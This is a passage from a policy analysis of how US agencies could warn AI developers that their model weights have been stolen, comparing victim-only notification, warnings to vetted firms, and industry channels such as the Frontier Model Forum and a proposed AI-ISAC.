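A ransomware notification can prevent the harm if it arrives before the encryption starts, whereas a notice about stolen weights may well arrive after the copying has finished. CISA's record is therefore good evidence that an agency can reach thousands of individual victims, but weaker evidence that a warning would help Firm C as much.

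In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a free service called Early Warning. An organisation signs up, registers its internet addresses and domain names, and gives a contact for alerts. The NCSC compares these details with feeds of malicious activity and alerts the organisation if something matches. The NCSC therefore knows in advance who owns a registered address and whom to contact. But a developer that forgot to register the addresses of a rented cluster could miss an alert about it. An intercepted boast about stolen weights might not contain an address, in which case NCSC staff would still have to contact the developer themselves.

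### Directive 191 and the duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn, but it almost certainly does not cover the theft of model weights. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in July 2015, an agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) explains that the duty covers such threats against a place of business. If an agency learned that a foreign group planned to kidnap one of Firm C's engineers to get a password, it would normally have to warn someone, but the directive would not apply if the group planned to steal the same password with a fake email.

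Even when a life is at risk, an agency can waive the duty to warn if a warning would unduly endanger its sources, methods or operations. It can also deliver the warning anonymously. The agencies seem to have taken on the duty voluntarily, because no statute or court ruling appears to compel it.

The directive can arguably be read more broadly. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), a post on a national security blog, points out that the National Security Agency had secretly interpreted "serious bodily harm" to include threats to property. Under that interpretation, the directive would require the agency to warn a company such as Sony about a major hack.

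This is probably wrong. The directive has its own definition of serious bodily injury, which requires a substantial risk of death or "serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment", and harm to a company's files does not meet it. The agency's broader interpretation also came from its rules on handling intercepted communications. Those rules might permit the agency to share a warning, but that would not oblige it to do so.

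A RAND researcher in Defense One (2022) likewise read the duty as covering only bodily harm, and suggested it may be time to extend it to cyber attacks and intellectual property theft. The Director of National Intelligence could do this by amending the directive. If the other terms stayed the same, the agency would still owe its warning only to the intended victim, and could still withhold it to protect a source.

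### If the agency calls the wrong company

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found misspelled company names in the FBI's records and one notice sent to the wrong contact. In another case, another company had bought the victim between the intrusion and the notice. A harder problem is that agents cannot always tell whether an attacker got in or only tried to, which is why the FBI's system listed "targeted entities" instead of victims.

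When the evidence is an intercepted boast, the agency also has to rely on the hackers' claims, and they might exaggerate or mistake a small test model for the company's best one. If the details point to Firm C but the weights came from Firm F, Firm C searches its logs needlessly while Firm F, unwarned, leaves the thief's route open. Firm C also learns that a rival has probably lost a model, so the rule no longer keeps the theft private.

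A defender of the rule can reply that if Firm C searches and finds nothing, the agency can warn the next most likely company. That works reasonably well when the logs are good and the notice is prompt. But one company in the audit heard from the FBI nine months after an intrusion, had trouble getting logs that old, and had to hire outside specialists. Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the hackers stole its signing key. If Firm C found nothing, the agency might have warned the wrong company, or the evidence of the intrusion might be gone. How often an agency would warn the wrong company depends on how strongly its evidence points to one firm.

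### If the same attacker is inside several developers

Firm C may not be the only victim. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google linked at least one entity tied to the hackers in the Microsoft case to the group behind Operation Aurora and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, a security company whose login codes protected tens of millions of users. If such a group is attacking the developers one by one and the agency warns only Firm C, the other seven won't know to look for it.

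Under the victim-only rule, the agency can still call each victim it identifies, and the 600 Salt Typhoon notices suggest that this is practical. But evidence about a particular company often appears only after the attacker has reached it. The agency might call Firm D a month after Firm C, when the attacker has already stolen Firm D's weights.

Firm C could warn the others itself, and the 2015 information sharing law would protect it while that law remains in force. But a company that has just lost its best model has little incentive to tell its competitors, and if the FBI is monitoring the intruder, it may well want Firm C to keep quiet.

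The aftermath of Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in January 2010, is a fairly strong argument for warning companies besides the victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the other major cloud companies took account of the attackers' interest in login systems when designing their own, while Microsoft did too little and suffered the 2023 break-in. Companies can therefore learn from attacks on others, though they may not act on what they learn. An agency could get some of this benefit by warning Firm C and publishing the hackers' methods without naming the firm, much as agencies did with Salt Typhoon, but it would then no longer be following a strict victim-only rule.

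### If nobody acts on the notice

The rule relies on one message reaching someone who believes it and can act on it. That often didn't happen in the Microsoft case. Microsoft began notifying individuals around 4 July 2023 by text message, email and pop-ups in an app. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some people never saw the notices and others took them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed it directly. The hackers had never needed his password because they were forging login tokens. He didn't learn that they had been in his account until the FBI contacted him a month later. After hearing that victims were disregarding Microsoft's messages, the FBI decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

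Microsoft sent notices to 63 high-profile people in the UK, and Britain's NCSC similarly feared that some would ignore them. It gave the most sensitive victims personal briefings, but identifying them was slow and difficult.

The Board made three recommendations about notification:

- Cloud companies, the government and phone makers should develop an easily recognisable alert for serious cases, like the "amber alerts" that American phones display when a child has been abducted.
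- Cloud companies should identify cases that threaten national security, check that those victims have received the notice, and tell them what to do next.
- Cloud companies and the government should find ways to connect victims with the right agencies and with other groups of victims.

A Microsoft-funded follow-up from the Institute for Security and Technology, *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support* (Knake, 2025), concluded that companies probably would not pay to build the amber alert just for rare, high-impact cases, given the technical and governance work involved. A system that covered every compromised account might attract more support. The cloud companies and others in Knake's working group generally agreed that notices are easy to deliver but hard to get people to trust, because criminals constantly send fake security alerts. Even people who believe a notice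 often don't know how to respond.

Most of this should be easier with AI developers. The people who ignored Microsoft's messages were mainly individuals with personal accounts, whereas Firm C has a security team. Knake reports that cloud companies can often reach large customers through the salespeople who already deal with them. An FBI agent who knows Firm C's security chief could likewise reach Firm C. The agent should phone or visit, because a thief reading Firm C's email would also see an emailed warning.

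The quality of the notice is harder to fix. Of the 14 victims that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General consulted, seven had received at least one notice that came too late or had too little detail to be useful. This is a small sample, but FBI staff acknowledged both problems and usually blamed classification. Agents said a useful notice should include the affected internet addresses, the dates, something to search for in the logs and an unclassified passage they could share. The auditors recommended that the FBI set a minimum standard for what a notice contains. In June 2026 they still listed this recommendation as "resolved", meaning that the FBI had agreed to act but the auditors had not closed the matter.

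### If the thief goes through a cloud host or supplier

Developers often keep their weights on other companies' computers, which makes it less obvious who the victim is. The FBI notifies the owner or operator of the computer "at the point of compromise". This can be a different company from the one that lost its weights:

| How the thief gets Firm C's weights | Whose computer the thief compromises |
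|---|---|
| Breaks into Firm C's own servers | Firm C's |
| Steals an administrator's key from the cloud host where Firm C rents its cluster | The cloud host's |
| Takes a password from a contractor's laptop and uses it to log in to Firm C | The contractor's, then Firm C's |
| Copies the model from a customer that runs it on its own machines | The customer's |

Even "owner or operator" is ambiguous for a rented cluster, because the host owns the machines and Firm C operates the software on them. Other official definitions fit Firm C more clearly. The Attorney General's guidelines on crime victims include institutions that suffer direct financial harm, and the older FBI guide refers to data that the victim "maintains or controls". FBI staff who work with victims told the auditors that there is no widely accepted definition of a cybercrime victim.

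In past cases, the government has contacted the most sensitive victims itself and left much of the rest to the supplier. When Salt Typhoon broke into telephone companies, the FBI contacted the small group of people whose calls and texts the hackers had obtained, but officials said it was up to the companies to notify their customers (Fortune, 2024). In the Microsoft case, the FBI spoke to almost all the victims with personal accounts but relied on organisations to tell their own staff.

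A developer that has lost its weights would probably count as sensitive enough for a direct call from the FBI. If the FBI left the warning to the cloud host, Firm C might have to wait. For example, Microsoft put off contacting CISA about the 2023 break-in until it was more certain of the details. It notified the Commerce Department a week after the State Department had raised the alarm, and later publicly named Commerce as a victim without telling it first. Commerce then struggled to investigate because it had not bought the premium service that would have recorded the hackers' earlier activity.

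The host may also be Firm C's competitor. Google and Microsoft both rent out computers and develop AI models, so a call to the apparent victim could tell a rival about Firm C's loss before Firm C knows. The agency may be unable to call Firm C as well, because it may not know whose model was on the compromised machines. The host knows, but law and contracts may prevent it from naming its customers without their consent. In 2023 the FBI did not get Microsoft's list of affected American accounts until 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department's tip.

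## The case for warning only trusted firms

An agency that wants to warn several developers usually has to remove details that might expose its source. Under the trusted-firm rule, the agency can share those details. It vets some companies in advance, and when it learns of a threat, it tells them nearly everything it knows.

In the earlier example, an informant watched a colleague copy files through a contractor's account on 3 March. In the sanitised warning, the agency asked the developer to check contractor accounts for large transfers in early March. If the developer has 400 such accounts and takes "early March" to mean ten days, its staff must check 4,000 daily logs. If they had the account name and the date, they would only need to check one. For a developer the hackers haven't reached yet, the most useful detail may be the name of the staffing firm that employed the contractor, since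 the firm may supply people to other laboratories too. But that name could also help the hackers work out who informed on them, so the agency would probably include it only in a classified version of the warning.

Some evidence suggests that detail matters, since FBI staff usually blamed classification when victims got notices that came too late or had too little detail to use. The 2011 pilot of Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS) seems to be evidence against this, because the NSA's secret data added little to what companies already had. But the pilot tested lists of technical signs, not information about who is targeting a company and how they work.

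Vetting is especially useful when the suspect is an employee. If an agency hears that a hacking group has paid someone at a laboratory, but not which laboratory, a notice to eight security teams might well reach that person. Sending it only to cleared staff lowers that risk, because they have passed background checks, they read the report in a secure room, and they can be prosecuted for disclosing it.

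An agency can't do this vetting in an emergency. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency therefore has good reason to decide which firms it trusts before a threat appears. But the delay is also a problem for the rule, because a start-up could plausibly go from its first large model to the frontier in less time. In the running example, Firm C has no clearance. A sensible version of the rule would always warn the apparent victim too, in as much detail as the agency could release.

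This section reconstructs the case from how classified programmes work. The closest thing to an official version for AI developers is a presidential memorandum from June 2026.

### What Memorandum 11 offers willing companies

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of War (the administration's name for Defense) and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to protect America's most advanced AI, including from distillation. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find weaknesses, help vetting staff, joint security research, protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

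Section 4(c) requires the officials to develop partnerships, but everything a partnership might include is optional. An agency could sign up a developer, run one exercise with it and never send it a warning. The only stated condition for joining is that a company is willing. The section doesn't mention clearances, existing contracts or the capability of a company's models, and it doesn't require agencies to accept every company that volunteers.

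The offer of support like a defence contractor's could be valuable to Firm C, which can't join the DIB CS Program. The firm would still have to deal with several agencies. Section 4(c) does not put the FBI or CISA in charge of any partnerships, although both regularly notify victims. Agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

Section 3(b) of the same memorandum could remove a company from the group of firms the government trusts. It directs the officials responsible for military, intelligence and other national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without approval.

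Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, for example to share threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

Section 3(b) is about contracts, so an agency could phone a developer about a break-in without an exception. The exception matters where sharing depends on a contract, as membership of the DIB CS Program does. It could also cover information that developers send to the government, since they see a good deal of hostile activity on their own services. The section's drafters apparently realised that ending a contract might cut off threat information. But a developer would be unwise to rely on a channel that needs an exception and a report to the White House.

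### The October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No agency appears to have published a list of partners, so it is unclear which firms, if any, joined.

The closest public development came the next day, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his administration's new term for AI, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA was absent from the project. The force might end up managing the partnerships, but its announcement is not evidence that they exist.

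Agencies may also have signed partners without announcing them. The NSA has a key role in a voluntary programme for testing AI models, and in August its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Secrecy helps because a public list would show attackers which developers were getting less help. But it also means that a developer outside the partnerships can't tell whether officials rejected it, forgot it or never considered it.

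### What the 2024 memorandum promised

Memorandum 11 replaced President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024), which had made it government policy to protect the AI intellectual property of industry, universities and civil society from foreign intelligence threats and, "as necessary", to give appropriate help. A developer didn't have to volunteer or hold a contract to be covered. But the policy named no form of help, so Firm C could not have told from the 2024 memorandum whether the government would contact it.

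The 2024 memorandum was more specific about looking for threats. It gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities that would help agencies spot foreign threats to American AI, and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might exploit them. Memorandum 11's main instruction on intelligence collection concerns foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. Studying a foreign laboratory's new model might reveal that it came from stolen weights, but monitoring the people who steal them seems more direct. Memorandum 11 also calls for a classified annex, which may cover this.

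Mike Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the new memorandum (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). That may be right for military AI generally, but the change for threat warnings is fairly large. The old policy covered the whole sector without saying what help companies would get, whereas the new one describes the help in detail and offers it to companies that agree to a partnership.

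### Four tests of trust

Officials now have at least four ways to call a company trusted, and they measure quite different things.

| Test | What the company needs | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Defence work that puts controlled information on its own systems | Unclassified reports through the DIB CS Program |
| Clearance | Vetted staff and, to keep documents, approved premises | Classified reports, if an agency chooses to share them |
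| Willingness | Agreement to a partnership under Memorandum 11 | Possibly threat intelligence and technical support |
| Selection as a "trusted partner" | Approval by a developer working with the government | Early access to powerful AI models |

Only the clearance directly tests whether a company can keep a secret. Agencies could add secrecy agreements or vetting to a Memorandum 11 partnership, and probably would before sharing anything sensitive, but then the vetting would be the test, rather than the partnership itself.

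The phrase "trusted partner" comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists critical infrastructure companies as an example.

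A trusted partner might be a bank that receives a model to find flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar model. The bank may have no weights of its own worth stealing. An agency that used the list of trusted partners for threat warnings could end up warning the bank about a theft from Firm C without warning Firm C's rivals.

A company's willingness to partner with the government is a poor guide to whether it needs help. A developer might decline a partnership because its lawyers are cautious, but foreign spies would want its model weights just as much. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies joining the framework under Order 14409 may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that the framework will have gaps if major developers stay out. Developers could also worry about facing such questions in partnerships under Memorandum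 11.

The reported terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence don't commit the government to sharing threat information with the companies that signed it. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits, oversight by a board committee and regular meetings to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. The companies could use their meetings to share information about threats with each other.

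### Foreign owners and laboratories abroad

Suppose Firm G has a foreign parent company, and Firm H is American-owned but runs its training cluster from a laboratory in London. Either could have model weights worth stealing, and a rule of warning only trusted firms would be awkward for both.

Foreign ownership generally counts against a company seeking a facility clearance, unless the company can keep its owners away from the classified work. This is a reasonable precaution, since the White House warned in 2024 that foreign competitors had used investment schemes, research collaborations and insiders to get American scientific knowledge. If Firm G's parent answers to the government behind the theft, a detailed warning might go straight to that government, but leaving Firm G out protects very little when the parent is a pension fund in a friendly country.

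Firm H may be unable to show the report to the employee who could act on it. Some Americans in its Washington office may have the security clearances to read it, while the engineer who could search the right logs is a British citizen in London. The 2024 memorandum acknowledged that American AI depends in substantial part on scientists and engineers who moved to the United States, so a company might have this problem even without an office abroad.

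Memorandum 11 doesn't address either case. Its phrase "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" could easily include a model that Firm H trains in London, and could arguably include one that Firm G trains in Texas for its foreign parent. The help with staff vetting might let a developer get more of its engineers approved. Otherwise the agency could sanitise the report for the London team, which loses detail, or ask a British agency to brief them, which takes time.

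### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The trusted-firm rule lets officials decide which firms count as trusted, and they could use that power against a company they dislike. A dispute that began with a contract negotiation suggests how this might happen.

By mid-2025 Anthropic met most of the criteria a government might use to decide which firms to trust. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, it held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

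On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or compel its services under the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

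Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached very different conclusions.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left "trust" as the only reason specific to Anthropic. She also noted that, the day after the designation, a Pentagon official had told the company "we are very close here" on a contract. In her view, the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose the wider penalties.

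The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a different law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) says in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

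The dispute also appears to have shaped Memorandum 11. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that the section on companies came from the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, saw a broader aim, to reduce dependence on single suppliers.

### Whether the dispute affected threat warnings

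There is no public evidence that Anthropic lost a threat-sharing channel. Judge Lin's account of how agencies carried out Trump's order includes blocked software, cancelled work and a Department of Homeland Security instruction to set up firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools. None of these would stop an official from phoning the company about a break-in.

Agencies also kept talking to Anthropic. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. Anthropic told the court that it remained in frequent contact with several agencies about the model. These conversations were about using Mythos, so they don't prove that anyone was sending warnings, but they show that the two sides could still reach each other.

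The indirect routes look more vulnerable. A developer in the DIB CS Program must leave if it loses its last defence contract. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have gone further. Companies that sell cloud computing and threat intelligence often work for the military too, and the ban, read literally, would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A cloud host that chose the Pentagon would no longer monitor the machines where a thief might look for Claude's weights. On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the ban, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised it.

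A company would find it much harder to challenge a withheld warning than a public designation. Anthropic knew about its designation because Hegseth posted it online, and it could show a court the contracts at risk. A developer that officials quietly left off a warning list would not know what it had missed. It might find out only after a theft, if at all. Neither the 2015 information sharing law nor Memorandum 11 gives it a right to be told.

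The possibility of losing warnings could make developers more careful about criticising officials, even if officials never withheld one. Anthropic made a related argument in its petition for a rehearing, saying that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

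### The government's reply

The Pentagon maintains that it was managing a military risk. In its memorandum on the designation, it argued that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions, had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, and might alter or disable a model the military depended on. The government told Judge Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. She didn't accept this, but at the appeals hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and a lack of trust in the supplier could justify the designation, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

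Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

This is a serious argument about what software the military should run, but it doesn't apply easily to warnings. Sending Anthropic a report about foreign hackers would not put Claude into a weapon. The main question for a warning is whether the company would keep it secret. The Pentagon's closest complaint on that point was that Anthropic had taken private negotiations to the press. An agency with a source to protect would reasonably care about that, but contract terms are very different from classified intelligence, and the Pentagon's memorandum, as Judge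 Lin describes it, does not accuse Anthropic of mishandling any classified intelligence.

A better reply for officials is that withholding a warning would also hurt the government. A foreign state that stole the weights of Mythos would gain the model's abilities whatever the White House thought of Anthropic. The government's behaviour in 2026 fits this fairly well, since it kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic after calling the company a security risk. Self-interest would probably lead officials to phone a company urgently about stolen weights. It gives them less reason to include the company in routine briefings, where leaving it out does no visible damage on any given day.

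Agencies could reduce the problem by deciding separately who gets contracts and who gets warnings. A company that lost a contract would then stay on the warning list unless officials also found that it couldn't protect secrets. Memorandum 11 only partly separates these decisions, because its exception for threat intelligence sharing is up to the agency head and lasts a year at most.

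## Warning developers through an industry body

An agency could also leave the choice of recipients to the industry. It would warn one body, such as an ISAC, which would then warn its members, so the body's membership rules would determine who got the warning. This is a version of the trusted-firm rule in which the body does most of the vetting.

Suppose five of the eight developers in the running example belong to an industry body. The agency gives the body one sanitised report about the intercepted boast. The body's staff remove anything that still points to Firm C and send the rest to a security contact at each member. The agency only has to contact the body, so it doesn't need to keep track of staff changes at five companies. But if Firm C is one of the three non-members, its rivals hear about the theft and it doesn't. The agency would have to phone Firm C as well, preferably before giving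 the body the report.

No American agency appears to warn AI developers through an industry body yet. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the largest developers set up, already passes threat information between its members. The Trump administration has promised an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI, but does not appear to have launched it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

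OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in what a model learns from);
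- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to frontier models or manipulate them without permission, including who may be responsible, how they attack and what technical signs they leave;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or operate autonomously.

A report about stolen weights clearly belongs in the second category, and so would the warning to check contractor accounts. But the agreement covers what the companies tell each other, and doesn't oblige any agency to tell the Forum anything.

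The Forum tested the process on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This was a fairly easy test, because nobody had a source to protect or a breach to hide. The notices also went to researchers, whereas a warning about hackers has to reach the people who can search the logs and disable accounts.

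In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It credited a legal and technical system that kept exchanges confidential and within antitrust law. The Forum did not report how many notices members had sent, how quickly they arrived or whether any had stopped an attack. The update is good evidence that rivals will use such a channel, but it provides little evidence of how the channel would perform on the day of a theft.

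The public learned in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. Sharing information helps detect distillation because one group can spread its queries over several developers. If a group opens 500 accounts at each of three companies, each company sees only a third of the accounts.

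### Who can join the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director listed them in testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Amazon and Meta were the last to join, in May 2024, and the Forum had announced no new members by September 2026.

That leaves out xAI and Nvidia, although the heads of both signed the White House accord that month alongside leaders from four of the Forum's members. It also leaves out Reflection, an American start-up that offers open-source models. Nvidia leads a separate body, the Open Secure AI Alliance. More than 30 companies had joined it by July 2026, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not, according to *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026). An agency relying on these bodies would have to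 warn both to reach Nvidia as well as those three companies, which are among the most obvious targets.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three tests:

- **Capability.** A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support safety research, and have a review process that can delay or stop a release.
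- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's work and support it financially for at least three years.

A developer could pass the capability test while being some way behind the leaders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In December 2026, a company's model would therefore have to beat the best model already in wide use in December 2025, and AI has improved quickly over the year.

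The safety test is more of an obstacle. It makes sense for a body that exists to promote safe AI, but it is an odd way to choose whom to warn. A developer that publishes no safety guidelines fails the test, yet a foreign government would gain just as much from its weights. None of the three tests measures whether a company can keep a secret, though the sharing agreement itself may impose confidentiality.

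The members also oversee the body that applies these tests, because their representatives make up its operating board and their fees fund it. It is unclear whether this has kept anyone out. Perhaps nobody has applied since 2024, or the outsiders didn't want to accept the safety conditions.

### The AI-ISAC

The White House proposed a government-backed alternative in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector such as water or finance.

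Seven months later, in February 2026, officials were still discussing the center's design. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described the proposal as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating private bodies and to balance government and industry leadership. He also hoped that a good design would keep the industry from setting up a separate group later. The industry already had such a group, the Forum, and Nvidia's alliance followed within six months.

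No agency appears to have announced a launch since then. CISA's weakness may be part of the reason. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to take its usual part in policy discussions, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the "Super Intelligence Force". The task force spent part of a 12 November meeting discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Those reports would go from companies to the government, the opposite direction from a threat warning.

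The AI-ISAC has no published rules on who could join. The Action Plan's wording suggests a broad membership that includes banks, hospitals and utilities as well as AI developers. Cybersecurity Dive expected developers to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses to things like new malware or flaws in AI models. In that arrangement, developers would mainly give warnings rather than receive them. If an agency wanted to tell developers about a theft of model weights, the AI-ISAC would need a smaller group with its own entry test. Otherwise, the news would also go to hundreds of companies with no weights to protect.

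Eligibility might become clearer if the government made AI its own critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposed this in August, with CISA as the lead agency. Officials would then have to decide which companies belonged to the sector, and the AI-ISAC could use the same list. The designation would also give developers access to a range of federal services, even if the AI-ISAC never launched.

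Meserole advised Congress in June to strengthen existing channels before building new ones, because trusted relationships already exist and new institutions take time. The AI-ISAC's slow progress supports the point that new institutions take time. But Meserole directs the Forum, which runs one of the existing channels, and so is not a neutral judge. Companies outside the Forum have no trusted relationship with it, though some have voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Meserole also counts as an existing channel.

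### The CISA playbook and Gold Eagle

Two other schemes resemble the AI-ISAC but would not replace it. The first is a playbook on AI security that CISA (2025) released in January 2025 for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together agencies, companies and foreign governments. The playbook sets out voluntary processes for sharing cybersecurity information. These can help a developer report a problem to the government, but they give nobody a right to a warning. They also work only if partners adopt them and CISA has enough staff to respond.

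The newer scheme is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which put the Treasury Secretary in charge of forming it "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" and others (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates, and sends the confirmed ones to software makers and others who need to act. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it together.

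| Channel | Who runs it | Who can take part | What it mainly carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Its six member companies | Companies the Forum admits | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities |
| AI-ISAC | Department of Homeland Security, if it launches | Undecided | Threats to AI security |
| CISA playbook | CISA | Partners in its collaborative | Cybersecurity information about AI |
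| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | AI developers and critical infrastructure companies | Software vulnerabilities |

Gold Eagle's entry rules are vague too. The group includes developers of open-source models, but the White House cyber director did not name any participants, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted shortly after the launch that it was not yet clear how companies would join or what rules would protect the information.

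According to Wiley, the clearinghouse does not handle active incidents, which companies should still report elsewhere. It would therefore not be the channel for telling anyone that hackers have copied Firm C's weights, but it could still help the other developers after some thefts. Suppose the hackers used an unknown flaw in the software that manages Firm C's cluster, and four other developers use the same software. Gold Eagle could report the flaw to the software's maker, and the four would receive a fix without learning that anyone had exploited the flaw, or where. This wouldn't work if the hackers had used a contractor's password, because there would be no flaw to patch.

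### Antitrust and distillation data

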